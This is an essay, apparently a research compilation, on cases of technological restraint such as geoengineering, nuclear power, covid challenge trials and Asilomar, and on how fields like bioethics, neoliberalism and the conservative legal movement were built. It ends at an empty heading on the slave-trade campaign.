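Most governments that could build a nuclear bomb have chosen not to. Scientists, regulators and voters have also held back civilian technologies, including nuclear power in Germany and Italy, experiments in cooling the planet, and faster vaccine trials during the covid pandemic. Society might have gained a great deal from these technologies, but it is often unclear whether any one company or government would have, so some of them may have been easy to give up. This explanation fits German nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe less well, because companies had a lot of money at stake in both and still could not prevent the restrictions.

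### How AI Impacts chose its cases

Technological restraint means not developing or using a technology despite a strong incentive to do so. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases of restraint in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because its customers might sue would not count.

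To find technologies that had been held back, researchers at AI Impacts brainstormed, asked other people and searched the literature, then picked promising candidates. Because they chose cases by outcome, the cases can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them in the case study series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others that the group has not investigated, such as airships, nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

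| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who objected | How they prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Most climate scientists, some environmental groups | Governments rarely funded research, and campaigners stopped individual experiments |
| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and thousands of lives | Local protesters, then national movements and parties | Safety rules that raised costs, referendums and government decisions |
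| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | Trillions of dollars and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards and regulators | Researchers can't run a trial without their approval |

### Cooling the planet

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the stratosphere. Aircraft could do the same deliberately, and AI Impacts estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. Known risks include damage to the ozone layer and shifts in rainfall, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly. AI Impacts considers these risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. That judgement depends on how bad climate change will be, and *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, argues that climate change has so far had marginal effects on human societies.

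Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, because most of them considered the subject taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, argued for studying it, and by 2009 the number had passed 50 a year. Field tests still met opposition. Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles, but Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reported that the project had been suspended and that scientists had still done no field experiments on the method in the stratosphere.

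Nobody has given up trillions of dollars yet by holding back geoengineering, since most of the benefit would come decades from now. So far, opponents have prevented only research. That restraint may be weakening. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), people increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy, and in 2025 a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million to develop it.

### Nuclear power

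After the 1973 oil crisis, France built many reactors without public or parliamentary debate, and they now supply about 70 percent of its electricity. In the United States, campaigners never persuaded the federal government to give up nuclear power, but safety rules became steadily stricter and sometimes changed while a plant was being built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American utilities have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia.

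Regulation was probably one of several causes, since growth in electricity demand also slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose. But Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* points out that costs rose sharply before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and cites a 1980 study that blamed regulation for a 176 percent increase.

AI Impacts estimates what Americans would save if nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and replaced it for a fifth of the country's electricity:

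800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

Replacing coal with nuclear power would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution, while replacing natural gas would prevent about 2,000. The higher figure is now hard to reach because by 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity.

Germany's and Italy's decisions to give up nuclear power were openly political. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum, shortly after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The German government extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 but reversed that decision after Fukushima, under pressure from mass protests and a rising Green party. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

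### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a smaller group of volunteers, which can give an answer in two months. The campaign group 1Day Sooner found 38,000 people willing to take part in covid challenge trials. Yet British officials did not approve the first covid challenge study until February 17, 2021 (Burrell, *First, Do Harm*), more than two months after Britain approved a vaccine.

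AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought the first vaccines forward by two months, because the ordinary trials took four. It spreads America's covid deaths evenly over 25 months and counts two months of them as avoidable:

1.1 to 1.4 million deaths × 2 ÷ 25 ≈ 90,000 to 110,000 deaths

AI Impacts thinks this estimate may be too low, because the vaccines arrived just after the worst months. But it could also be too high, because the calculation treats two months of earlier vaccination as two months without covid deaths, and many people died after vaccines were available. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000. That may be too low, because new variants appeared and people took fewer precautions.

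Both figures depend on researchers being ready to infect volunteers by July 2020. They would first have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which takes at least eight months by AI Impacts' own account, so they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Exposing volunteers to people who were already ill would have been faster, but much riskier for the volunteers. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes another study, which put the time saved at one to eight months. Challenge trials would probably have saved lives if researchers had prepared for them before the pandemic, but the possible gain in 2020 was smaller than the largest estimates.

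### Why restraint worked, and who would have profited

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) proposes several explanations for the three cases. Korzekwa's main doubt about all of them is that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted, because the benefits would have been spread across society. If so, even a weak objection would have been enough, and we can learn little from the cases about how to stop a technology that someone badly wants.

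One explanation is that social norms are powerful when regulation backs them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would face more than a fine, because doctors and regulators might refuse to work with it again. German nuclear power is the best test of this explanation. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) puts the value of the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes at about €73 billion in extra profits for energy companies. The companies lost the extension a year later, and one of them, Vattenfall, sued for €4.7 billion. France had similar incentives but different norms, and it kept its reactors. Norms and law can therefore defeat a large private interest, at least within one country.

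Scientists can also hold back a technology while few people work on it. Governments tend to defer to what looks like the official scientific view, and a few prestigious researchers can shape that view, as Crutzen did. But the evidence for this comes mostly from geoengineering, where it is most doubtful that anyone had much to gain from going ahead. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year after costs, which is less than some large countries already spend on climate policy. A coastal city could build sea walls for no more than geoengineering would cost, and an oil company would gain only marginally. The researchers whom scientists and campaigners stopped worked at universities and had no product to sell.

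Opponents of nuclear power often cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Such events may cause opposition or merely give existing opponents a good example. The timing in Germany and Italy suggests that accidents do have an effect, strong enough in Germany to overcome the companies' interest. But Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, and French governments kept their reactors after the same accidents.

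The fourth explanation is that the people who make safety decisions have good reason to be cautious. In the United States, institutional review boards decide whether medical research on people is ethical. They share little of the credit if a trial leads to a discovery, but they get the blame if it harms someone. This explanation fits vaccine trials well, though it's unclear how much the companies wanted challenge trials. According to AI Impacts' case study, Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand was not changing quickly and the same sales might simply have come sooner. There is better evidence from the autumn of 2020, when the White House wanted a vaccine before the presidential election and clearly had a lot to gain from one, but American regulators did not give way.

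Slower learning may explain why restraint lasts. Builders usually get better with practice, so costs fall by a roughly constant fraction each time total output doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − fraction saved)ⁿ

If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20 percent, four doublings bring it down to 41 percent of the original. If opponents stop construction after one doubling, it stays at 80 percent. Nuclear power followed a curve like this until about 1970, when costs began to rise. Slow construction can't fully explain the rise, since costs also rose in France, which built dozens of reactors. Opposition also holds back geoengineering, because governments won't use it without evidence that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that could provide the evidence. A technology that nobody has developed looks unprofitable, so people may have little temptation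 to build it today partly because others held back earlier.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Geneticists once restrained themselves without waiting for a regulator. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into living bacteria. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might infect laboratory workers, and Berg decided not to go ahead. A year later the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that made such experiments much easier.

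In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that can copy itself, and combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium had no legal force, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

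About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Alex Capron, who was there, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were more excited about the research than worried. On the last night a law professor frightened them with a talk on who would be liable if someone got hurt. The next day they voted to resume the research under rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk.

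The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, turned this principle into guidelines in 1976. Each type of experiment needed a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). It also needed a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, with higher levels requiring bacteria that were less able to survive outside the laboratory. At EK2, only about one in 100 million was supposed to survive there. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants. Companies also followed the rules, although they faced no such penalty.

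The NIH soon relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some high schools taught them. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

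People still disagree about whether Asilomar was a success. The historian Luis Campos, quoted by Cernea Clark (2025) in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, says it has been seen in three ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as a self-serving way for an elite to avoid regulation. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the conference, hold the first view. They argue that scientists gained public trust and avoided restrictive national laws by acting early and openly. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) is more critical of the approach to self-regulation that Asilomar made famous.

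Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, concluded that the dangers were close to nonexistent, so the rules can't have prevented much harm. They did improve safety in laboratories, where many newcomers had little training in handling microbes. It is uncertain whether the rules would have worked against a real danger, since the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

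The participants also had mixed motives. Several noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Many wanted to keep the government out, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science. They gave up important work for the seven months of the moratorium, but they might not have given it up permanently.

The organisers also did not try to deal with deliberate misuse, and they kept biological weapons off the agenda. An international treaty banning those weapons took effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but secretly continued a large weapons programme. The geneticists had far more to lose by cheating, because they worked openly and depended on grants and their colleagues' approval.

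The field's small size also helped. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that a meeting like Asilomar is hard to imagine now that the tools are cheap and widespread. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases, including Szilard's secrecy campaign and Asilomar. Small fields, support from respected scientists and a threat of government action seemed to make such efforts more likely.

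### Wider collections of cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples in his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including technologies that people were slow to adopt and others that they deliberately abandoned. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries, for instance, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological weapons, and the Soviet government cancelled an early version of the internet.

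Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. That is plausible, but a list of unbuilt technologies can also make restraint look more common than it was. Many of them were expensive, impractical or unnecessary, so giving them up took little restraint. Others were missing because nobody had thought of them, which is why weavers worked for thousands of years without the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. Maas accepts that it is often hard to establish why a technology wasn't built.

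Even when a technology was held back, the explanation given for it can be wrong. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy roads. Maas credits treaties with ending this use of weather control, but the United States stopped in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods. According to Harrison, it stopped two days after a journalist exposed the programme.

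Harrison studied cases in which protesters or other campaigners opposed a technology, and estimated how many percentage points their opposition added to the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels its stratospheric experiment | 30–60 |
| European governments stop approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
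| British researchers cancel a similar stratospheric experiment in 2012 | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Governments ban some uses of CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

These are Harrison's rough personal judgements, based on a few hours of research per case. Harrison had also taken part in protests against AI. The table can't show how often protests against technologies succeed, because Harrison chose cases in which protest might have mattered. The estimates do allow for other causes. For example, Harrison gives protesters less credit for the British experiment because some of its engineers had applied for a patent, which created a conflict of interest.

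Genetically modified crops are the most useful case for judging the doubt about profits. A seed company can patent a plant and charge farmers for it, so it captures much of the value. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. They still lost most of the European market, and by 2023 farmers there were growing only one modified crop. Campaigners won without a disaster to point to, mostly by presenting the crops as unjust. European shoppers also had little to gain from the crops, which probably helped the campaigners.

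### How long restraint lasted and whether it did good

| Technology | How long people held it back | Effect, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months for the paused experiments, then a few years of strict rules | Safer laboratories and slightly slower research |
| Covid challenge trials | Until vaccines were already in use | Probably some lives lost |
| New American reactors | Decades, with few exceptions | More deaths from air pollution |
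| German reactors | All closed since 2023 | About 1,100 extra deaths a year from closing the first half |
| Modified crops in Europe | Since the late 1990s | Disputed |
| Stratospheric cooling | Still untested | Unknown |
| CFCs | Lasting, with almost all production ended | Many skin cancers prevented |

Most of these cases are delays, or bans that a later government could lift. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut down after Fukushima. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time well, as the geneticists did when they worked out safety rules. CFCs are the clearest case of a technology that has stayed abandoned, and companies had good substitutes for them.

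Restraint that led to deaths came about in much the same way as restraint that saved lives. When Germany closed nuclear plants, fossil fuels replaced part of their output. Economists arrived at the figure of 1,100 deaths by comparing this with what would have happened had the plants stayed open. They valued the reduced risk of accidents and waste at $0.2 billion a year, and the higher operating costs and climate damage at $3.4 billion. The Japanese government has confirmed one radiation death from the Fukushima accident. Deaths from air pollution are spread over many years and places, and no one can say which ones a reactor would have prevented, so people seldom blame politicians and regulators for them.

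## How new academic fields and schools of thought were built

In the 1970s, scholars in the new field of bioethics wrote the principles that American ethics boards use to judge medical experiments. Foundations paid for much of the field's early growth. Free-market economists and conservative lawyers also started as small groups with long-term plans and came to influence governments and courts. Events they did not control, such as research scandals, inflation and the deaths of judges, helped all three groups, so only part of their influence came from their plans.

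### Cases chosen with AI in mind

Field-building is deliberate work to grow a young area of research or advocacy. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied eight fields and movements for Open Philanthropy, which expected to use the lessons first in its work on AI risk. He chose cases largely because they resembled AI safety as it was in mid-2016 and because good histories of them existed.

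He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much more quickly. He spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, for example, and warns that his impressions of the cases he studied quickly are more likely to be wrong.

Muehlhauser's main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. For a research field they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and new centres, and for a movement they include student clubs and popular media. His cases don't give a reliable success rate, because he chose ones with good histories, and historians write more about fields that grew than about fields that faded. This mildly biases the sample towards successes, though he did include two fields that stalled, which allows some comparison.

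American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is a typical case. From the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation paid for research, training and new centres, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It also worked with grantees to get questions about older patients into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. The population was ageing anyway, though, and the government's health service for veterans may have done even more for the field.

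### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans left medical ethics to doctors, and doctors' organisations did little work on it. From 1903, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics.

By then doctors faced new questions, such as who should get a scarce dialysis machine and when a heart donor counts as dead. Reports of abuses in medical research had also shaken public trust. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed commission to study such problems. Christiaan Barnard, the surgeon who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him the commission would be "an insult to your doctors". Barnard's former teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. Congress still set up a national commission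 on research ethics in 1974.

Theologians and philosophers were ready to advise it, partly because foundations had been paying them to work on these questions. Muehlhauser puts the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of it went to two research centres. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors supported the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971. In a memoir that Open Philanthropy quotes, the Hastings Center's co-founder Daniel Callahan recalled expecting a staff of four or five at most, but it had 15 by the end of the decade.

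The career of the philosopher Tom Beauchamp shows how the money turned into influence. Around 1973 the Kennedy Institute gave him an office, a secretary and research assistants. In 1975 he and a colleague, James Childress, began writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which says doctors should respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. In December 1976 Beauchamp joined the national commission's staff, where he drafted the Belmont Report, the basis of American rules for research on people.

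Medical schools then started to require ethics courses, and 84 percent did so by 1984. There had been no market for medical ethics textbooks before, so teachers used the one by Beauchamp and Childress. Hospitals also set up ethics committees. A 1983 survey found them in about 4 percent of larger hospitals. Two years later, after a presidential commission had encouraged them, the figure was 60 percent, although the two surveys may not have covered the same kinds of hospital.

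The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks bioethics grew because American doctors had left a gap in medical ethics. European doctors had the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept their authority over medical ethics. The Dutch medical association, for instance, negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. So new technology alone can't explain the American result. But Baker's comparison doesn't show how much the grants mattered, because the United States had both the gap and the generous foundations.

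Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, but government agencies such as the National Endowment for the Humanities also paid for early work. The scandals and the commission would probably have created demand for experts anyway. Without the grants, those experts might have been mostly doctors and lawyers, who would have approached the field differently.

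According to Callahan, the large foundations that had supported the Hastings Center stopped making regular bioethics grants after the 1980s. The field survived, probably because hospitals and medical schools needed it by then. People still disagree about whether it has made patients better off. Critics complain that bioethicists reduce complicated medical decisions to a few abstract principles and that they took authority from the people who treat patients.

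### Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics

Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. By 2015, about half a century after cryonics began, only about 250 people had been preserved. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler promoted from the 1980s, would use tiny machines called assemblers to build objects atom by atom. Both ideas became well known, but neither attracted much research money.

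Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics and nanotechnology. Advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. In cryonics these were cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, and in nanotechnology they were chemists. The scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed it had brought the newcomers large grants.

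They responded by keeping the newcomers out. The cryonicist Mike Darwin, who is not a neutral source, says that cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, changed their society's bylaws to exclude them and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Congress and President George W. Bush also largely left Drexler out when they wrote the federal nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, and the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science.

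A simpler explanation is that the ideas did not work. Nobody has revived a preserved person or built a general-purpose assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility may entirely explain the slow growth, and he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference.

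Other fields in his study suggest that rudeness alone seldom ruins a new field. Bioethicists offended doctors, and the first scholars to apply economics to law told family lawyers that almost everything they wrote was wrong. Both groups still prospered because they could quickly offer something other people wanted to use. Bioethicists could also appeal to courts and Congress. Cryonicists had no such alternative because they needed the cryobiologists' skills and equipment. Insulting established experts is therefore most dangerous for a field that depends on them.

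Exclusion can also prevent a fair test of an idea, as opposition has done with geoengineering. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing could do, and it recommended experiments to find out. Both ideas probably stalled mainly because their prospects were poor, but the hostility made it harder for anyone to show otherwise.

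### Neoliberalism

Neoliberalism is a loose name for a school of thought that favours free trade, privatisation, deregulation and limited government. In 1938, when many intellectuals preferred central planning, 26 thinkers met in Paris to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. One of them was Friedrich Hayek, who thought no central authority could know enough to plan an economy and who had a long-range plan for changing people's minds.

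Hayek's first great success was *The Road to Serfdom*, his 1944 attack on socialist planning. It became a bestseller, and the Dallas Fed (1999) reports that an American book club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version. But the book had little effect on policy. In 1945 British voters elected a Labour government, which carried out much of what the book had condemned.

Hayek then concentrated on a smaller audience. In 1947 he founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, where sympathetic scholars could develop their ideas together. He explained his reasons two years later in *The Intellectuals and Socialism*. Most people, he argued, learn about new ideas from teachers, journalists, ministers and other "secondhand dealers in ideas", and once the more active of these accept a set of beliefs, the public follows almost automatically. He thought socialists had won them over by describing a whole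 new society, while liberals had argued about practical details. He wanted liberals to show the same "courage to be Utopian" and leave the compromises to politicians.

Members of the movement spent the next 25 years working out policies that few governments wanted. In the 1970s, prices and unemployment rose together, which damaged confidence in the Keynesian policies that most Western governments followed. Chile's military government brought in economists trained at the University of Chicago, and voters in Britain and the United States elected Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Milton Friedman, an economist who had been promoting free markets for decades, wrote in a 1982 preface that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around" (quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation).

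In *The Tide in the Affairs of Men*, Milton and Rose Friedman (1989) attribute the change in public attitudes mainly to experience, including inflation, high taxes and the failures of socialist economies. They think ideas mattered more as alternatives for governments that had to change course than as a means of persuading the public. The Friedmans had written two of the movement's best-known books and had good reason to credit books with more influence, so their account is more believable than most participants' claims, although they call it a conjecture.

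They also compare how people received the two books, which recommended the same policies. No popular American periodical reviewed *Capitalism and Freedom* when it came out in 1962, but every major publication reviewed *Free to Choose* in 1980. The public had become far more receptive, though the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to the crisis and how much to 18 years of campaigning. Left-wing governments in France, Australia and New Zealand also freed their markets, so the change did not depend on conservatives winning elections.

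Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that its policies benefit large companies and rich people, who can afford to promote them. Hayek had warned that a liberal who accepted support from "men of affairs" would lose the trust of intellectuals. But he also arranged for a businessman's foundation, the Volker Fund, to bring the economist Aaron Director to Chicago. Much larger sums came later. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005) describes how a weak economy and new regulations led American companies to give much more to conservative policy groups in the mid to late 1970s.

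Business would also have benefited from these policies in the 1950s, when they had little influence, so self-interest alone can't explain the timing. The crisis and the extra money came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Either way, a group whose ideas don't make anyone richer should not expect the same support.

By the Friedmans' standard, Hayek's strategy had changed the debate much more than it had reduced the size of government. American government spending rose from 25 percent of national income in 1950 to 44 percent in 1985, and the Friedmans thought the country was further from a free society than it had been 30 to 40 years earlier.

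### The conservative legal movement

In the 1960s, American courts extended the rights of defendants, welfare recipients and minorities, with help from lawyers supported by the Ford Foundation and other donors. Conservatives objected and started winning presidential elections, but they could not easily change the law. Somin (2009) explains in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* that voters can create demand for legal change, but a movement also needs trained lawyers, organisations to bring cases and judges willing to rule its way.

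*The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, is the standard history of how conservatives built that movement. Teles used internal documents and interviews with leading conservatives. According to the Washington Examiner's *Justice for All*, the Olin Foundation, one of the movement's main funders, gave him free access to its archives. This let him follow the funders' decisions closely.

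The first attempt at conservative public interest law went badly. Reagan's supporters in California helped found the Pacific Legal Foundation in 1973, and similar firms followed in other regions. They were modelled on liberal public interest law firms, which bring cases to change the law rather than to earn fees. But Southworth, who interviewed 72 lawyers, found that the early conservative firms mostly filed briefs in other people's cases and often let their donors' interests decide what they worked on. Local businesses paid for much of this work, and they tended to abandon their free-market principles when a regulation favoured them.

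In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of these efforts in a report for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative funder.

| What the first firms did | What Horowitz recommended |
|---|---|
| Organised by region | Organise by issue, mostly near Washington |
| Relied on business donors | Become more independent of business |
| Reacted to cases that liberals had brought | Develop a positive set of ideas over the long term |
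| Counted briefs as achievements | Stop funding work that is easy to measure but has little effect |
| Looked like defenders of corporations | Persuade students and young lawyers that conservatism is a moral cause |

Several foundations changed their grants as a result, and by the 1990s they were supporting a second generation of firms. The Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991) focused on particular principles. They brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some, which the first firms had rarely done.

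The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* (2024) treats Horowitz's report as the real beginning of the movement, a role many writers had given to a 1971 memo in which Lewis Powell, later a Supreme Court justice, urged business to defend itself in the courts. Washington and Lee University's *Powell Memorandum* shows that much of the Powell memo's reputation dates from the 1990s and 2000s, when writers looking for the movement's origins rediscovered it. The case for Horowitz is stronger, because funders changed what they paid for after reading his report. But other reports from the time reached similar conclusions, and the movement's two most successful projects did not start with him.

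Law and economics is a field that uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. The law professor Henry Manne spent years raising money for it. He ran multi-week seminars that taught economics to law professors, and later ran courses for federal judges. Ash, Chen and Naidu measured how those courses affected the judges' rulings. Manne also ran fellowships that helped economics students take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic jobs.

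Foundations then paid for programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had one, competing schools wanted one too. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on these programmes between 1985 and 1989.

Manne was also promoting an approach that produced results quickly. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". Legal scholars had neglected economics, so even simple points could lead to important articles. Many who took up the approach were not conservatives. The approach would probably have spread without Manne, but more slowly and perhaps to fewer judges.

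The other project was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students started in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in mostly liberal law schools. It organises talks and debates, often with liberal speakers. Members met there, and Republican governments could later find lawyers and judges through these contacts. Teles argues that this worked because people came to the debates, and to Manne's seminars, out of interest, and recruitment was a by-product.

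Elections were the most important outside event, but they were not enough. Republican presidents filled all ten Supreme Court vacancies between 1969 and 1991, yet in 1992 the Court still upheld a constitutional right to abortion. In 2022 it ended that right with the votes of five Republican appointees. Donald Trump had picked three of them from lists that Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society helped draw up. Better information about candidates probably made a difference. But Trump could appoint three justices only because he won a close election, two justices died, and Senate Republicans had refused to consider Barack Obama's choice for one of the seats. Opponents of abortion had also built their own organisations, and Somin points out that Teles pays little attention to them.

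### Learning from the conservatives without copying them

Many liberals have wanted a Federalist Society of their own. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Teles says the most serious mistake is to copy the conservatives' organisations, "mimicking rather than learning". The Society solved a particular problem, the isolation of conservative students in liberal law schools. A group that already has many allies in universities may need something quite different. The first conservative law firms had made the same mistake when they copied the form of liberal firms but not their independence.

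Teles draws some general lessons. The conservatives criticised their own work harshly, and most of the improvement came from new organisations because the old ones were slow to change. Their funders backed many projects and learned from the results. The conservatives also revised their ideas, and after years of debate they settled on asking judges to interpret the Constitution by its original public meaning rather than simply to show restraint.

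Teles's view of how to judge progress is more controversial. The conservative foundations relied on their own impressions of the people they funded and accepted goals that might take decades. In *Long Before McCutcheon, Conservatives Invested in Pushing Our Legal Culture Rightward* (Holland 2014), Teles says that liberal funders want figures showing a return within two or three years. Patience suits a field whose results come late, but it also makes failure harder to notice. Conservative donors put millions of dollars into the first law firms before Horowitz told them the firms were not working. Teles studied a movement that corrected its mistakes. Historians would have much more trouble finding funders who trusted their own judgement and never learned they were wrong.

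## What histories of social movements show

Some researchers study the histories of individual movements to learn whether campaigners should ask for a small reform or a complete ban, and whom they should choose as allies. Counts of past campaigns show how often movements win, but don't answer these questions. One of the best documented movements is the British campaign against slavery, which first targeted the slave trade rather than slavery itself. It won partly because of a war, revolts by enslaved people and a slump in sugar profits. Researchers have also looked for lessons that hold across several movements, but there is little evidence for them.

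### How the Sentience Institute builds a case study

The Sentience Institute studies past movements mainly to help people who campaign for farmed animals. Harris explains in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (2021) that the institute's researchers first look for a movement that resembles the animal movement. Animals can't campaign for themselves, so the institute prefers cases in which allies did most of the campaigning. It gives low priority to the American civil rights movement, which Black Americans led themselves.

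Harris suggests that a poor comparison may have hurt the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its leaders had drawn on the American civil rights and Indian independence movements, whose members were fighting for their own rights. Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals.

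The researchers rely mostly on books and articles by historians and social scientists, and use original documents such as parliamentary records to fill gaps. They write a chronology of what happened and keep most of their claims about causes in a separate section, so that readers can check one against the other. Harris (2019) complains in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature* that historians often mix events with claims about their causes. Some historians have refused to discuss counterfactuals at all, and E. H. Carr called them a "parlour game with the might-have-beens of history". The institute does discuss them, but usually concludes only that something probably contributed to an outcome, not how much.

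The institute's last step is to compare movements. It gives more weight to a tactic that is associated with success in several different settings. It warns that a single case is weak evidence, because a movement can win in spite of its tactics. It also lists every lesson a case seems to support, including some that its researchers doubt because of other evidence.

### The campaign against the slave trade

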